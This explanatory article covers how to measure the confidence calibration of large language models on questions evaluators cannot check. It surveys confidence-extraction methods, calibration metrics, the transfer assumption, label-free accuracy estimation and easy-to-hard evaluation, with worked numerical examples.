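# Measuring confidence calibration on questions whose answers evaluators cannot check

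## Confidence, calibration and the missing answer key

Calibration is the match between the confidence attached to a set of answers and the share of those answers that are correct. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attach similar probabilities to answers about chemistry, law or mathematics. A user who knows that nine in ten answers marked 90% are correct can decide which of them to act on and which to send to a specialist. To test calibration, researchers compare the model's confidence with an answer key, a record of the correct answers or of verdicts on the model's answers. Such keys are plentiful for trivia and school mathematics but often missing for the hardest questions people ask models.

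Suppose a model submits a 300-page proof of an open conjecture and reports that it is 90% sure the proof is correct. After weeks of reading, specialists have found no mistake but are still not sure that there is none. Even a final verdict on this proof would be little evidence of whether the model is well calibrated, because a correct proof is compatible with 90% confidence and also with 60%. The model is well calibrated at 90% if about 90% of the answers it gives that confidence are correct, and nobody knows that fraction for proofs of this kind.

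The 90% is a made-up figure, but readers have faced this problem in practice. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework under much of particle physics. The prose version runs to 1,147 pages, which the five physicists who examined it "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They accepted the result because of a second version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the five physicists, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), explain that they still had to settle a harder question, whether the theorem proved was the theorem announced. The theorem in the Lean version was slightly too weak at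 first, and they had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. A critical blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, still disputes supporters' claim that the work solves half of the prize problem. So people can disagree about what to enter in the answer key even when a computer has checked the proof.

### How researchers obtain a confidence

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) does this after the model answers, with a prompt that begins "Provide the probability that your guess is correct". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) instead shows the model its full response again and asks for a score from 0 to 100. Any chatbot can be asked for a number, including commercial ones that reveal nothing of their internal workings, but the number can be nearly uninformative. *Distilling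 Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked only for a percentage, report close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

Token probabilities offer a reading that does not depend on what the model states. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or a piece of one), and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The product of these probabilities over an answer is the probability of that exact wording. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean. For an answer with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ to a question $x$ this is

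$$c_{\text{token}} = \left( \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, x) \right)^{1/T}.$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71. Both measure how predictable the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true. In a 300-page proof, the geometric mean would probably reflect little more than the conventions of mathematical prose.

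A third method has the model mark its own work. The researcher shows it the question and its finished answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads off the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{“True”})}{p(\text{“True”}) + p(\text{“False”})}.$$

*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) credits this method to Kadavath and colleagues (2022). The method turns a long answer into a single judgement, so the length of the proof no longer directly distorts the confidence score. The model may still be unable to judge the proof.

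Finally, one can ask the model the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. If 14 of 20 runs give the same answer, the confidence in that answer is 0.7. A model can repeat the same mistake, however, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) acknowledges that consistency alone does not guarantee correctness. Counting final answers is also uninformative for proofs if every run sets out to prove the same theorem, because every run then reaches the same conclusion. In that case one has to count something else, such as how many runs prove the conjecture and how many refute it.

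Most published methods are variations on these. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods. Ten use token probabilities, thirteen use consistency among responses, and four, including P(True), use the model's own assessment. The methods are not interchangeable, and small details matter a good deal. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) fixed the answers of five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text before the answer when reading its token probability. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this alone changed whether stated numbers or token probabilities were better calibrated. A calibration result therefore applies to a model and a specific procedure for extracting confidence, and using it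 for new questions requires keeping the procedure the same.

### Scoring confidence against a key

Each answer $i$ in a set of $N$ has a confidence $c_i$ and a label $y_i$ from the answer key, where $y_i = 1$ if the answer is correct and $y_i = 0$ if it is wrong.

A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten of equal width, and plots the share correct in each bin against the bin's average confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

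Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N} \left| \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \right|,$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ answers with average confidence $\text{conf}_m$ and share correct $\text{acc}_m$. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

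$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Draw one correct answer and one wrong answer at random. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{correct}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(c_{\text{correct}} = c_{\text{wrong}}),$$

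so that 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is what coin tosses would achieve.

Suppose a model now gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 36 are right, and 50 at 60%, of which 30 are right. The 60% group falls on the diagonal. The 90% group is right only 72% of the time, a gap of 0.18, and it holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.09. For the Brier score, the 36 right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the 14 wrong ones 0.81 each, while the 30 right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each and the 20 wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 23.7, which divided by 100 answers gives 0.237. The AUROC is about 0.57. If errors are independent, a calibrated model would get about 45 of its 50 answers at 90% right, give or take two, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

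A model can score perfectly on either calibration or discrimination and badly on the other. The model in the example is right 66 times in 100. If it had put 66% on every answer, its ECE would be zero and its AUROC 0.5, so its confidence would be perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out which answers to trust. Its Brier score would even improve, to 0.224. If it had instead put 95% on each of the 66 right answers and 85% on each of the 34 wrong ones, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but its ECE would be 0.322. This miscalibration is easy to correct by reading 85% as "wrong", but only someone with the answer key would know to do that.

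The Brier score depends on both properties. When all the answers in a bin share one confidence, it equals a calibration penalty, minus a term called resolution, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it grows as the bins' accuracies move further from the overall figure. In the example the sum is 0.0162 − 0.0036 + 0.2244 = 0.237. Better resolution justifies the extra computation needed to count repeated answers. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agreement among samples had roughly twice the resolution of stated confidence, and the best Brier score of the signals compared, with about ten times the computation. The models were open-weight and the questions came from public benchmarks.

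Real models show the same split between discrimination and calibration. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a stated probability before and after they answered. Before solving logic puzzles, Claude ranked them fairly well by its chance of success (AUROC 0.767), but its stated probabilities were far off (ECE 0.341). On trivia, its ranking was weaker (AUROC 0.656) but its calibration was much better (ECE 0.071). After Claude worked through the puzzles, both measures were worse (AUROC 0.695, ECE 0.472). Kale capped every output at 450 tokens, which may have cut longer deductions short, so the size of these errors is a poor guide to models that reason at length. Kapikiran and colleagues report a "Calibration-AUC", which despite its name is an ordinary AUROC and so measures discrimination.

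### Four reasons an answer cannot be checked

All of these measures depend on $y_i$, and the next section proves that unlabelled answers, however many, cannot replace it in general. Researchers can instead run a proxy test, a measurement on questions or relations that they can check, and treat the result as evidence about the target questions, which they cannot check. The closest proxy depends on why the answer key is missing.

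Sometimes the evaluator who has to rely on an answer lacks the skill to judge it, though someone else could. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI wrote of its attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems, that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". Expert-written question sets suit this case because specialists write the answer key once and anyone can then use it. Easy-to-hard splits also suit it. The researcher has the answers to all the questions, calibrates the model on the easy ones, and uses the hard ones to stand in for questions the evaluator cannot check.

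In other cases, competent readers exist but there is too much to read. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day over a sign error, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that it revised 14 others. Three withdrawals in 722 don't establish an accuracy above 99%, because the manuscripts nobody has read may also contain errors. The natural remedy is to have experts thoroughly check a random sample, which should be drawn from all the problems posed to the model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant,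 so even a perfect audit of the manuscripts would leave the model's confidence on the remaining problems untested.

Evaluators cannot score a prediction about an event that has not happened, such as next year's election, however much money or expertise they have. The obvious proxy is a set of forecasting questions that resolve within weeks or months, but it is unclear how much calibration on those questions tells us about calibration on questions that take decades to resolve.

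The remaining questions have no known answer and no date by which one will be known. Researchers can build synthetic tasks in which they fix the answer first and then hide it from the model. Without an answer key, they can measure whether the model's repeated answers agree, or whether its stated probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability and the known logical relations between the events. Where solutions are easier to verify than to find, experts can check a sample of the model's proposed solutions to unsolved problems.

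Formal proof can take a question out of this last group even if nobody understands the answer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Independent mathematicians then ran several proof-checkers over it and found every step valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026) reports that Alpöge, who worked with Claude, admits he does not yet fully understand the code, and that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put his confidence in the proof at 98 or 99%. People still have to confirm that the statement at the top of the file correctly states the Riemann hypothesis. Few questions outside mathematics and programming can be checked this way.

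### The transfer assumption

To use a proxy test as evidence about the target questions, one has to assume that answers given at one confidence level are correct equally often in both places. In symbols, for every confidence level $c$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid c, \text{proxy}) = P(\text{correct} \mid c, \text{target}).$$

This is the transfer assumption, and it does not require the model to be well calibrated on the proxy. In the worked example, answers given with 90% confidence are right 72% of the time on the proxy. If the assumption holds, the unreadable proof also has a 72% chance of being right, and its reader can correct the stated 90% to 72%.

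One reason to doubt the transfer assumption is that target questions tend to be harder. In the worked example, suppose the model still gives 90% confidence to 36 of every 66 right answers and 14 of every 34 wrong ones, but its overall accuracy falls from 66% to 20%. The AUROC stays the same, because right and wrong answers get the same mix of confidence as before. But answers given 90% confidence are now right only about 25% of the time. For the transfer assumption to hold, the model has to detect that the questions are harder and lower its confidence accordingly.

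Stable discrimination is therefore weak evidence of calibration. Kapikiran and colleagues found that when questions moved from general knowledge to medical entrance exams, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 65% to 42%, while the AUROC of its P(True) scores fell only from 0.71 to 0.64. They conclude that self-assessed confidence stays informative in specialised fields. That is a reasonable conclusion from AUROC, which measures ranking, but it doesn't show whether a score of 0.9 corresponded to the same accuracy on both sets of questions.

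Kale comes closer to a direct test. He translated English trivia questions into Marathi, then had native speakers write 201 new questions from local Marathi news. When GPT-5.4 stated its confidence before answering, its ECE was 0.195 on the English trivia, 0.205 on the translation and 0.421 on the local questions. For Claude the three figures were 0.071, 0.122 and 0.378. Calibration worsened much more when the required knowledge changed than when only the language did. The comparison is limited because ECE averages over confidence levels, human graders gave partial credit only on the local set, and Kale warns that the two Marathi sets differ in more than locality. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows a similar gap, measuring confidence as the average stated score among the runs that share the majority answer. On a scale of 0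 to 100, the ECE was 17.62 on questions from the training distribution and 30.53 on questions from outside it. The paper's training method lowered these to 9.67 and 18.19, but the second was still nearly double the first.

Every proxy test relies on some form of the assumption that results on checkable questions carry over to the target questions. An easy-to-hard split assumes this across difficulty, and a forecasting test assumes it from near events to distant ones. Expert-written sets require results to carry over from questions somebody has answered to questions nobody has, and synthetic tasks require it from constructed puzzles to problems that arose on their own. Agreement among samples can be converted into a probability of being right only if a given level of agreement corresponds to the same accuracy on checkable and target questions. A random sample of the target questions requires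 the weakest assumption, since chance alone decides which answers the experts read, but the experts' verdicts must be right. Coherence tests are a partial exception because they can reveal an error without an answer key or any assumption about transfer. If a model gives 70% to a statement and 50% to its negation, at least one of the numbers is wrong, whatever the question. But passing the test doesn't show that the numbers are right, because 70% and 30% would be just as coherent if the statement were false.

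## What unlabelled questions can reveal on their own

Suppose a model answers 400 target questions and gives 90% confidence to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated on these questions if 360 of the answers are right, and its ECE is 0.9 if all 400 are wrong. An evaluator without an answer key cannot distinguish these cases, because the recorded questions, answers and confidences would be the same for any number of right answers.

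Collecting more answers does not help. Write $x$ for the question, $a$ for the answer, $c$ for the confidence and $y$ for the missing label. Their joint distribution splits into two factors:

$$P(x, a, c, y) = P(x, a, c)\; P(y \mid x, a, c).$$

However many unlabelled answers there are, they determine only the first factor. The second can be any function with values between 0 and 1. If it is a constant $r$, accuracy is $r$ at every confidence level, and the unlabelled data are the same whatever $r$ is. Only contradictions between related answers, which a later section on coherence covers, narrow the possibilities. Reasonable doubts that accuracy could be 0% for a model that does well wherever anyone can check it rely on its record on other questions, so they already assume some form of transfer.

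Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, calculate how much error this ignorance causes. Two sets of questions can have identical unlabelled records even though answers given at 90% confidence are right 60% of the time in one set and 80% in the other. An evaluator who must replace the 90% with a single number, without knowing which set they have, does best to choose 70%. For either set, their Brier score is then 0.01 worse than if they had known the true accuracy. This limit remains even if the evaluator also has the predictions of a fixed probe, a small model trained to guess whether an answer is right.

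### How a new kind of error breaks the transfer assumption

A proxy test fills in the second factor with the transfer assumption, which sets accuracy at each confidence level equal on the proxy and the target questions. But answers at one confidence level usually fall into several kinds $k$, each with its own accuracy, so

$$P(\text{correct} \mid c, \text{target}) = \sum_k P(k \mid c, \text{target})\; P(\text{correct} \mid c, k, \text{target}),$$

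and likewise for the proxy. Unless changes happen to cancel out, transfer requires both the mix of kinds and the accuracy within each kind to stay the same.

Suppose a model answers 400 proxy questions with 90% confidence and gets 360 right. It also answers 400 target questions with 90% confidence. For 240 of these it uses familiar methods and gets 216 right, which is again 90%. Its answers to the other 160 rely on a theorem that it misremembers and that wasn't required for any proxy question, and only 40 of them are right. Its accuracy on the target questions is 256 out of 400, or 64%, although its confidence scores are the same as on the proxy questions.

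Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate accuracy without target labels. Most of them date from 2020 to 2022 and were designed for image classifiers. Each relies on a different assumption in place of the missing labels.

### Reweighting the questions that have answers

The easiest case is when the proxy already contains the troublesome questions, but in the wrong proportion. Dey and colleagues imagine a model that gives 80% confidence to every answer and is right except on questions that involve converting minutes to hours, which make up a fifth of the proxy. Its ECE on the proxy is zero, but if half of the target questions involve such conversions, its accuracy on the target set is only 50%.

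Importance weighting corrects for this by counting each proxy answer in proportion to how much more common its question is among the target questions:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_P(x)}.$$

Conversions get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and all other questions get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. In a proxy of 400 answers, the 320 right ones count as 200 and the 80 wrong ones also count as 200, so the estimated accuracy is 50%, which is correct. The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of questions changes but the chance of answering any given question correctly stays the same.

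Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, applied these weights to calibration. They took photographs from two categories and reversed the ratio between them from 1:4 to 4:1, so they knew the true weights. Recalibrating the classifier on the original mix raised its ECE on the new mix from 0.134 to 0.163. Recalibrating with the weights instead lowered it to 0.040, close to the 0.037 they reached using labels from the new mix. On real datasets they had to estimate the weights by training a second classifier to distinguish the two sets of images, and the results were mixed. ECE fell from 0.206 to 0.077 when they moved between two collections of handwritten digits, but rose from 0.038 to 0.125 between Amazon product images and DSLR photographs.

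The weights are defined only where the two sets of questions overlap. In the example of the misremembered theorem, $p_P(x)$ is zero for 160 of the 400 target questions. Reweighting can account for the 216 right answers among the remaining 240, but the other 160 could all be wrong or all be right, so the target accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. A small overlap also makes the estimate sensitive to individual answers. If only 4 of 400 proxy questions had been conversions, each would have a weight of 50, and a single lucky answer would move the estimate by 12.5 percentage points.

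Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, also note that the two distributions have to be close. Like Pampari and Ermon, they compute the weights from learned features that make the two sets look more alike. This keeps the weights finite, but it adds no evidence about how the model performs on questions unlike any in the proxy. Unsolved research problems are a difficult case because, unlike every proxy question, they have answers that nobody can check.

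### Thresholds and the impossibility result

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduces average thresholded confidence, a method that needs no weights. Suppose 200 of 1,000 proxy answers are wrong. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and places a threshold just above the 200 least confident, say at 0.62. If 350 of 1,000 target answers fall below 0.62, the estimated target accuracy is 65%. The answers below the threshold need not be the wrong ones, but the estimate is accurate only if their number matches the number of errors in each set.

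This gives an estimate of overall accuracy but not of how the errors are spread over confidence levels, so it provides only a lower bound on the ECE. The ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so if the average confidence in the example is 85%, the ECE is at least 0.20.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work in general. Without further assumptions, the labelled proxy and the unlabelled target determine a classifier's target accuracy only if they also determine the probability of each label for every target question. Anyone who knew those probabilities could build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is as hard as solving the task.

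For example, a model answers yes-or-no questions and says "yes" only when a certain cue is present. On the proxy, half of the true answers are "yes", and the cue appears in 90% of the questions whose true answer is "yes" and in 30% of the others. The cue therefore appears in 60% of all proxy questions, and the model is right 80% of the time. On the target questions, the cue appears in 84%. Under covariate shift, the cue is as reliable as before, and the accuracy is 77%. If the cue is instead more frequent because 90% of the true answers are now "yes", the accuracy is 88%. The unlabelled data fit both explanations equally well, so no method that relies on them can give the right accuracy in both cases.

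How well the threshold method works in practice therefore depends on which shifts occur. The version that generally performed best gave accuracy estimates that were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on naturally collected variants of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The average error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points when the familiar categories contained subcategories absent from training. That test is the closest to a new kind of question, and every competing method did worse on it.

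### Disagreement between separately trained models

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of image classifier twice and found that the two copies gave different labels about as often as a single copy was wrong. When the copies differed in both training data and random starting point, they disagreed on 34.8% of the test images, and their average error was 33.6%.

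Jiang and colleagues trace the match to calibration. Take two possible labels and consider all the images for which a fraction $q$ of the trained copies choose label A. Two random copies disagree on such an image with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the copies as a group are calibrated, A is the true label for a fraction $q$ of these images. A random copy then errs with probability

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q),$$

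which equals the rate of disagreement. For $q = 0.9$ both are 18%. But if A is the true label for only 60% of these images, the error rate is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42%, and the copies still disagree on 18%.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the approach circular because the theorem assumes calibration on the target data, and checking that assumption requires the labels the method was supposed to replace. In an ensemble of 25 networks, calibration deteriorated as disagreement rose, and it was worse on images from a different source. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the circularity. The empirical pattern still held approximately for many changes of image style, though it failed for pre-trained networks when the images changed from photographs to sketches.

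Few people can afford to train a large language model twice, so in practice evaluators compare different models. Two models that each get 20% of the questions wrong may disagree on anywhere from 0% to 40%, depending on how often their errors coincide. Language models' errors coincide often. On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more correlated errors, so disagreement may become a worse guide as models improve. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and all of the Claude models tested were wrong on 6 of 46 graduate-level science questions, and wrong answers shared across the two companies' models tended to come with high confidence. The sample is small, but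 an evaluator who relied on disagreement would have missed any question on which all the models made the same mistake.

### Borrowing calibration from another model

More recent work on language models uses a second source of confidence in place of labels. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot, tends to make a model overconfident. They run both versions on unlabelled multiple-choice questions and keep those on which both choose the same option. On these questions, they adjust the temperature, a single number that flattens or sharpens the chatbot's probabilities, so that they match the raw model's as closely as possible. On MMLU, a public test covering 57 subjects, this lowered the ECE of Gemma-3-12B from 23.68% to 8.60%, compared with 9.75% when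 the temperature was fitted with labels.

The result is impressive for a method without labels, but it depends on the raw model being calibrated on the questions used. Luo and colleagues could confirm the improvement because these benchmarks have answer keys. For research problems, the evaluator would have to assume the raw model is calibrated, and Kirsch and Gal's objection applies again.

Dey and colleagues use a probe as the second source. They train it on labelled proxy answers, use it to score the unlabelled target answers, and fit a curve that maps the model's confidence to the probe's average score. The probe can be wrong about individual answers as long as its errors cancel out at each confidence level. But if its average score is ten points too high for answers at 90% confidence, the corrected confidence will also be ten points too high, no matter how many target questions there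 are. There is some reason to expect such biases. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that estimators trained on labelled questions learn which regions of the question space are easy, but that this knowledge does not carry over to a different set of questions. Average token log-probability, which requires no training, held up substantially better.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between a model's own sampled answers in place of labels. When the language of the questions changed, the method's average ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But according to the paper, the method's statistical guarantee no longer applies when the distribution of questions shifts.

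### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a pattern that comes with a partial check of its own. They took large collections of image classifiers and measured how often each pair agreed on familiar images and on shifted ones. For six of the eight shifts in their main comparison, the pairs lay close to a straight line once both percentages had been converted with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function. Accuracy followed nearly the same line. An evaluator can therefore estimate the slope $a$ and intercept $b$ from agreement, which takes no labels, and apply them to accuracy:

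$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_T) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P) + b.$$

For a re-collected version of a standard photo test, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A classifier with 95% accuracy on the original test should therefore score 88.6% on the new one. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

When the pairs do not lie on a line, the evaluator can see this and distrust the estimate. This happened with images of tumour tissue and with wildlife photographs from camera traps, where the predictions were off by about 5 points. But on another re-collected photo test, the predictions were off by 3.9 points even though the pairs lay almost perfectly on a line. The check can also miss a new error that every classifier acquires, because accuracy then falls while agreement stays the same.

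For language models, the method also requires a suitable collection of models. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested fine-tuned copies of pre-trained models. The pattern appeared reliably only when each copy began fine-tuning with a different random final layer. Models pre-trained on different data and fine-tuned on the same task could also show it. A chatbot that answers ordinary prompts has no new final layer to randomise, so the evaluator must compare models from different companies, which share errors.

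### The distribution of confidence as a warning

Unlabelled answers show the distribution of confidence. They give the size and average confidence of every bin in the formula for ECE, so only the accuracies are missing. The evaluator can see how many answers a rule such as "accept anything above 90%" would let through and how many it would leave for experts to read.

The distribution can also reveal that the target questions differ from the proxy in some way that affects the model's confidence. Suppose the model gives 90% confidence to half of 400 proxy answers but to only 30% of 400 target answers. The difference is about six standard errors, far too large to be chance. But it doesn't show whether the model has lowered its confidence by enough. One method that Garg and colleagues tested assumes that accuracy changes point for point with average confidence. Its estimates were off by 5.8 points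 on the natural variants of ImageNet and by 21 to 29 points on the unfamiliar subcategories.

Accuracy can fall even when the distribution of confidence scores stays the same. The misremembered theorem lowered the model's accuracy by 26 points without changing any confidence score. A better check would also use the questions themselves. A classifier like the one Pampari and Ermon trained to tell two datasets apart could identify the target questions that least resemble anything in the proxy, and experts could start with those.

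## Calibrating on easy questions and testing on hard ones

Target questions are usually harder than the proxy questions, so the model has to lower its confidence on them by the right amount. An easy-to-hard split tests whether it does so, using only questions with known answers.

The researcher ranks the labelled questions by difficulty and divides them into levels. She then hides the labels of the harder levels and uses the easier ones to fit a curve that converts the model's confidence into an accuracy. Next she records the model's answers and confidence on the hard levels, and only then reveals the labels. For each difficulty level $d$ she calculates the calibration gap,

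$$\text{gap}(d) = \text{conf}(d) - \text{acc}(d),$$

which is positive if the model is overconfident. She plots the gap against difficulty, both for the model's original confidence and for the adjusted one.

Suppose answers given at 90% confidence are right 80% of the time on the easy levels, so the curve converts 90% into 80%. On the hardest level, the model gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, and 25 of them are right. The adjustment reduces overconfidence on those answers from 40 points to 30.

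In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested two standard ways to fit the curve, using five open models and three sets of mathematical word problems. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls as confidence rises. Both substantially reduced calibration error on the set used for fitting, and isotonic regression often needed only 50 labeled examples. But transfer between question sets was often asymmetric, so a curve fitted on one set may work on a second even though a curve fitted on the second fails on the first.

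### Choosing a measure of difficulty

The result depends on what the researcher means by "hard". School grade is the simplest measure, since many question sets already record it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used grade and five other human measures: expert ratings, the cognitive skill required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. In a set of school word problems, they called a problem easy if it took two or three steps and hard if it took six to eleven. Their seventh measure was based on how poorly other models predicted the answer.

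Human solving time is perhaps closer to what people usually mean by difficulty, and it puts a one-minute puzzle and a one-month proof on the same scale. But it depends on who solves the problem, and none of the seven measures records it directly.

All of these describe difficulty for people, which can be quite different from difficulty for language models. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the latter from the results of thousands of models on six public question sets. They used the Rasch model from educational testing, which gives each model $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $\beta_i$, and sets

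$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit more able has a 73% chance. The question rankings from the human measures of difficulty were mostly quite different from the ranking by model difficulty. The number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. Harder questions tended to have longer answers in one set and shorter answers in several others.

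A simpler version of the same idea is the share of other models that fail a question. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, calculated this share for eight models on 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics. Its rank correlation with human difficulty was 0.354 on one collection and 0.535 on the other. When they split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' rankings correlated at 0.849 on one collection but only 0.519 on the other, so the choice of reference models matters. It matters even more if the tested model is much stronger than the reference models. In a separate comparison on 200 questions, two smaller models averaged 0% on the hardest band, while GPT-5.4 answered a third of those questions correctly.

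The researcher could also ask the tested model how hard each question is. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam. Accuracy was about 67% on each of the two quartiles they rated easiest, 59% on the third, and 38% on the hardest. The models could pick out the hardest problems, but their ratings were only weakly related to accuracy on the rest.

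### Why the tested model's failures should not define "hard"

It is tempting to call a question hard if the tested model got it wrong. This makes even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gives 90% confidence to 500 answers, of which 450 are right, and 50% confidence to the other 500, of which 250 are right. Its ECE is zero. The researcher now collects the 300 questions it got wrong and calls them the hard set. Fifty of them had 90% confidence and 250 had 50%, so the average confidence is

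$$\frac{50 \times 0.9 + 250 \times 0.5}{300} = 0.567.$$

Accuracy on this set is zero by construction, so the model appears overconfident by 57 points. On the remaining 700 questions, its average confidence is 76% and its accuracy is 100%, so it appears underconfident by 24 points. In the plot, overconfidence appears to rise steeply with difficulty, although the model was well calibrated at every level.

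One remedy is to use the first set of answers to choose the hard questions and a second set to measure accuracy. If each answer has the stated chance of being right and errors are independent between runs, the model gets about 170 of the 300 hard questions right on the second run. This 56.7% accuracy matches its average confidence, so the false gap disappears. But a model that gets a theorem wrong may make the same mistake on every run, and then much of the false gap remains.

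Using other models' failures to define difficulty avoids this direct link, which is why Bao and colleagues left the tested model out of the group whose error rate they used. But models share many of their mistakes. In the example, suppose a second model also gets 250 questions wrong out of the 500 that the first model answered with 50% confidence. If the two models' errors are independent, the first model is right on about half of those 250, which matches its confidence. If 200 of the errors coincide, the first model is right on only 50 of the 250, or 20%, and appears overconfident by 30 points. Some of that gap may reflect a real failure to recognise hard questions, but some may come from mistakes the two models happen to share.

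Choosing hard questions by the tested model's confidence causes a different problem, because it leaves out the most dangerous questions, the hard ones on which the model is confident. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a rule that lets a model answer only if its token-probability score passes a threshold, which is set to keep errors within a chosen limit. With a threshold fitted on easy questions, the model answered none of the hard ones, so it made no errors on them. The paper warns that this result was almost guaranteed, because the same score had been used to select the hard questions.

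### How much the gap grows

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on 38 tasks from eight domains, split into a Standard and a Hard subset. The Standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, an older collection of varied tests, and the Hard tasks came from newer benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam. The models answered each question and rated their confidence from 1 to 10 in the same response.

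The gap was larger on the Hard subset than on the Standard tasks for all twelve models. It rose from 0.108 to 0.372 for GPT 5.2 mini and from −0.025 to 0.196 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Claude was therefore slightly underconfident on the Standard tasks and clearly overconfident on the Hard ones. Someone who looked only at the Standard tasks would have concluded that Claude's confidence needed almost no correction.

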